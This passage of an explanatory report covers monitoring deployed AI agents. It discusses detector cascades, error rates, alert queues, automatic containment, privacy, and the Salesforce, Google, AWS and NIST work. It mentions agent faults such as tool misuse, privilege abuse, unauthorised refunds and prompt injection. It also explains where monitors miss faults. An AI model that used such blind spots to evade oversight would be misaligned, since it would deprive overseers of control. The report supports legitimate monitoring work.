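Here the multiplier is (100/99,900) / (2,921/1,804), or about 0.0006. A run that the detector rates 90% likely to be faulty has only a 0.6% chance of being faulty in live use, while one rated 99.9% has a 38% chance. The 5% cut-off corresponds to a rating of about 98.8%. The correction assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated, but XGBoost's often aren't, so the shop should check the corrected probabilities against the alerts that staff have already read.

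### Cheap detectors first, people last

The usual response to so many false alarms is a cascade:

1. A cheap detector scores every session.
2. An LLM judge reads the sessions that the detector flags.
3. People read the sessions that the judge also considers faulty.

Judging only the 3,400 sessions that SVDD flags would cost about $200 a day, compared with about $6,000 for all 100,000. These estimates assume one trace per session and the price that Zhang and colleagues paid to diagnose a full trace.

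How well the cascade works depends on the judge. In the table, the judge screens SVDD's alerts using a threshold that lets through 10% of the false ones. Its scores for faulty and normal sessions follow bell curves of equal width, and its mistakes are independent of SVDD's.

| Second stage | Real faults left | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 3,300 | 2.8% |
| Judge with an AUROC of 0.95 | 82 | 330 | 20% |
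| Judge with an AUROC of 0.65 | 22 | 330 | 6% |

The weaker judge is realistic. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Advani that tested five judges with five prompting strategies on τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench. The judges had to detect false success, where a run looks successful but has failed, and no combination of judge and strategy had an AUROC above 0.65. A judge may do better on more obvious faults, such as a refund issued twice, but the shop should still measure its judge on its own flagged sessions before letting it discard any.

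The cascade's recall is the product of the two stages' recalls, which with the better judge is 96% × 85%, or about 82%. No later stage can recover a fault that the first detector misses, and these misses are systematic. For example, a first stage based on counts and timings may miss nearly all the refunds that the agent promised but never issued, so a simple check for the missing tool call should run alongside it and send its own alerts to the second stage.

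Staff should also read a random sample of the sessions that nothing flagged, like the random audits used to check calibration. This is a good way to discover common faults that nobody anticipated, but it takes a long time to measure recall for rare ones. If SVDD misses four faults a day among 96,600 unflagged sessions, staff who read 300 sessions daily will find one about every three months. If they find none in ten days, the 95% upper limit is still about 96 missed faults a day, so SVDD might be catching only half of all faults.

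To save effort, staff can sample more heavily just below the alert threshold and weight the results to account for each session's chance of selection. They can also plant known faults in test sessions and count how many reach a person, although planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones.

### Two documented designs

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial cascade. Lightweight statistical and machine-learning detectors pick out unusual sessions. A second layer analyses those sessions and gives a verdict with a plain-language explanation. A third examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters. The service looks mainly for security problems, such as tool misuse, privilege abuse, runaway loops and agents that abandon their declared role. These categories overlap with scope monitoring, but the overview does not list confidence calibration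 among them.

The service works from logs after the event, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The overview describes how Google designed the service but gives no precision, recall or false alarm rate, so it isn't evidence of how well the service works.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends building a baseline for each agent from measurements that suit its job. For a customer support agent, these might be the number of emails sent and how often it retrieves other customers' records. For a coding agent, they might be commits and commands. AWS recommends limits that adapt to normal variation and says they produce fewer false positives than fixed ones, but it gives no figures. It also recommends alarms on evaluation scores, since quality may fall before activity looks unusual.

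### 1.8 million prompts and fewer than 30 alerts

*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), a conference talk by two Salesforce security data scientists, is one of the few public accounts with numbers from a live system. It describes a monitor for Agentforce, the platform on which Salesforce's customers build agents. The monitor reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading the prompts.

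According to a summary of the transcript of *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the platform has more than 12,000 active agents a day across 55,000 organisations. The monitor compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. It measures, among other things, how many database calls a session makes, what proportion of the data it retrieves, and whether it touches fields the agent rarely uses. It scores each measurement by its distance from the baseline in standard deviations, and gives higher priority to sessions that are unusual on several counts. Agents usually behave more predictably than people, so the agent's baseline is especially useful for suppressing false alarms.

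The team tried two elaborate ideas that failed. The first was a score for the complexity of database queries, meant to catch attackers writing complicated ones. It mostly reflected how developers had designed the agents, because the agents write the queries. The second was a set of slow joins between data tables, and dropping them cut retraining time to a third. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data gave better signals. The team kept the detector simple partly so that a language model could explain each alert accurately to an investigator.

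Thirty alerts a day is a workload that a team can manage, but the number reveals neither precision nor recall. Both of these invented situations would produce it:

| | Real abuse cases | Alerts | Real alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitor | 25 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 96% |
| Poor monitor | 300 | 30 | 3 | 10% | 1% |

Any operator can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold. The speakers recommended tuning the detection logic to produce the desired number, so the low count is partly a design choice. Still, even if all 30 alerts were false, there would be only one false alarm for every 60,000 prompts, although the rate per session would be higher. At the time of the talk, in March 2026, the team was still building a system to score past alerts as right or wrong, which it would need to calculate precision.

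The team reading these alerts also has others to handle. Salesforce has described a security team handling several hundred alerts a day from across the company. Thirty more would add modestly to that load, while the 467 from XGBoost could double it.

### Who acts, and how soon

AWS recommends sorting alerts into three queues. Performance anomalies, such as slow responses, go to automated investigation, behavioural anomalies go to human review, and anything relevant to security goes straight to emergency response. If every alert has the same urgency, people start to ignore them all.

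A behavioural alert should also go to someone who can fix its cause. For drift, that is usually an engineer who knows what changed in the latest release. Alerts about out-of-scope conversations should go to whoever owns the written scope, since the fix may be to change it. Overconfidence alerts should go to whoever decides which of the agent's decisions skip review. If the model's provider caused the problem, the organisation running the agent can only report it, adjust its own software or switch models.

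Salesforce's monitor ran in daily batches, which delayed alerts until 12 to 24 hours after the session. The company planned to score sessions while they were running. A new agent's baseline took about 14 days to settle, and analysts may lose trust in the monitor if they aren't warned to expect extra alerts during that period.

A queue of unread alerts can cause long delays. If 467 alerts arrive each day and staff can read 300, the backlog grows by 167 a day. After a month it holds about 5,000 alerts, or 17 days' work. Reading the most serious alerts first is sensible, but staff may then never read the others, which has the same effect as a higher threshold.

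For serious security alerts, AWS recommends that the system act before anyone reads them. It first saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, because investigators need it. It then revokes the agent's credentials, because an agent that has only been stopped can restart with the same permissions. Finally, it signals dependent systems to switch to a fallback. AWS also recommends requiring more than one person to approve the agent's return, and testing the procedure every quarter.

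Shutting off the agent on every alert requires far better precision than sending alerts to a review queue. XGBoost produces 370 false alerts a day, about one every four minutes, and each would cut off the refund agent for every customer. A less drastic option is to hold only the flagged payment until someone has reviewed it. Then 467 customers a day would wait a little longer, but the detector would have to run before the payment, which a batch system can't do. Salesforce planned to let its monitor end sessions or revoke access automatically only after a team of its own staff had attacked the system as an exercise.

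### Reading customers' conversations

A monitor that reads conversations can catch more, but it exposes more private information. Google's service requires the operator to record the content of prompts and responses, whereas Salesforce treats prompts as its customers' data and works from records of what the agent did. Salesforce's approach works well for detecting bulk data theft, which shows up in database calls. It would not work for detecting mortgage questions put to the card agent, because an out-of-scope answer may involve no unusual action.

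Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, cite a warning by Chan and colleagues that metadata such as timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user. They also cite Pratt and Tanjaya, who note that sharing logs that contain personal data without consent may be illegal and may also break promises to business customers. These restrictions can prevent an operator from sending logs of a faulty run to the provider that could explain it.

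Software can read the text and pass on only a score, so that no analyst sees the conversation. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) describes a proof of concept at Salesforce that did this. It combined records of data access with scores from the platform's filters for toxic language and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent). It then grouped agents by similarity to find the unusual ones. The operator still has to let the filters process the text, and an analyst who sees only the score can't easily tell whether an alert is false.

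Another option is to run the first stage on metadata and let staff open the text of flagged sessions only, recording who opened each one and why. False alarms would then intrude on customers' privacy as well as cost money. Staff would open about 370 falsely flagged conversations a day with XGBoost and about 3,300 with SVDD. The random sample adds 300 more, so the shop should tell customers that staff may read some conversations.

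### What the official guidance covers

Published error rates are hard to find, which is part of a wider lack of established practice in monitoring deployed AI. In NIST AI 800-4, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues concluded that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for this monitoring were still "nascent". They had reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities.

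Participants wanted ways to set baselines and the thresholds that should trigger a review. They lacked datasets with verified answers, and according to one of the papers reviewed, labels from live use are often late, expensive or unavailable. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Others said that each use needs its own metrics, which makes standard tools hard to build, and that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost.

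Rao and colleagues also recorded basic, unresolved questions about alerts. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another asked how to balance automated and human testing.

The report collected opinions and published work but did not test any monitors. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before most of the existing experiments on agents. Those experiments provide more measurements of error rates, but mainly on benchmarks and simulated faults, so the field still lacks methods validated in live use.

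Newer guidance has concentrated on serious incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA published in October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. The two on detection are monitoring for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors. Others include giving agents a clear scope, defining levels of severity in advance, rehearsing the response, and opening a channel for outsiders to report problems. The reporting channel matters because users were the first to notice drift in several of the best-documented cases.

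The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises the operator's policies, limits or security. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so repeatedly paying refunds above the agent's £50 limit might qualify. Rejecting valid claims or being 20 points overconfident probably would not, even if it did the shop more harm.

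NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. "SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's current term for advanced AI. The areas for future work listed in the announcement include monitoring, collecting evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.
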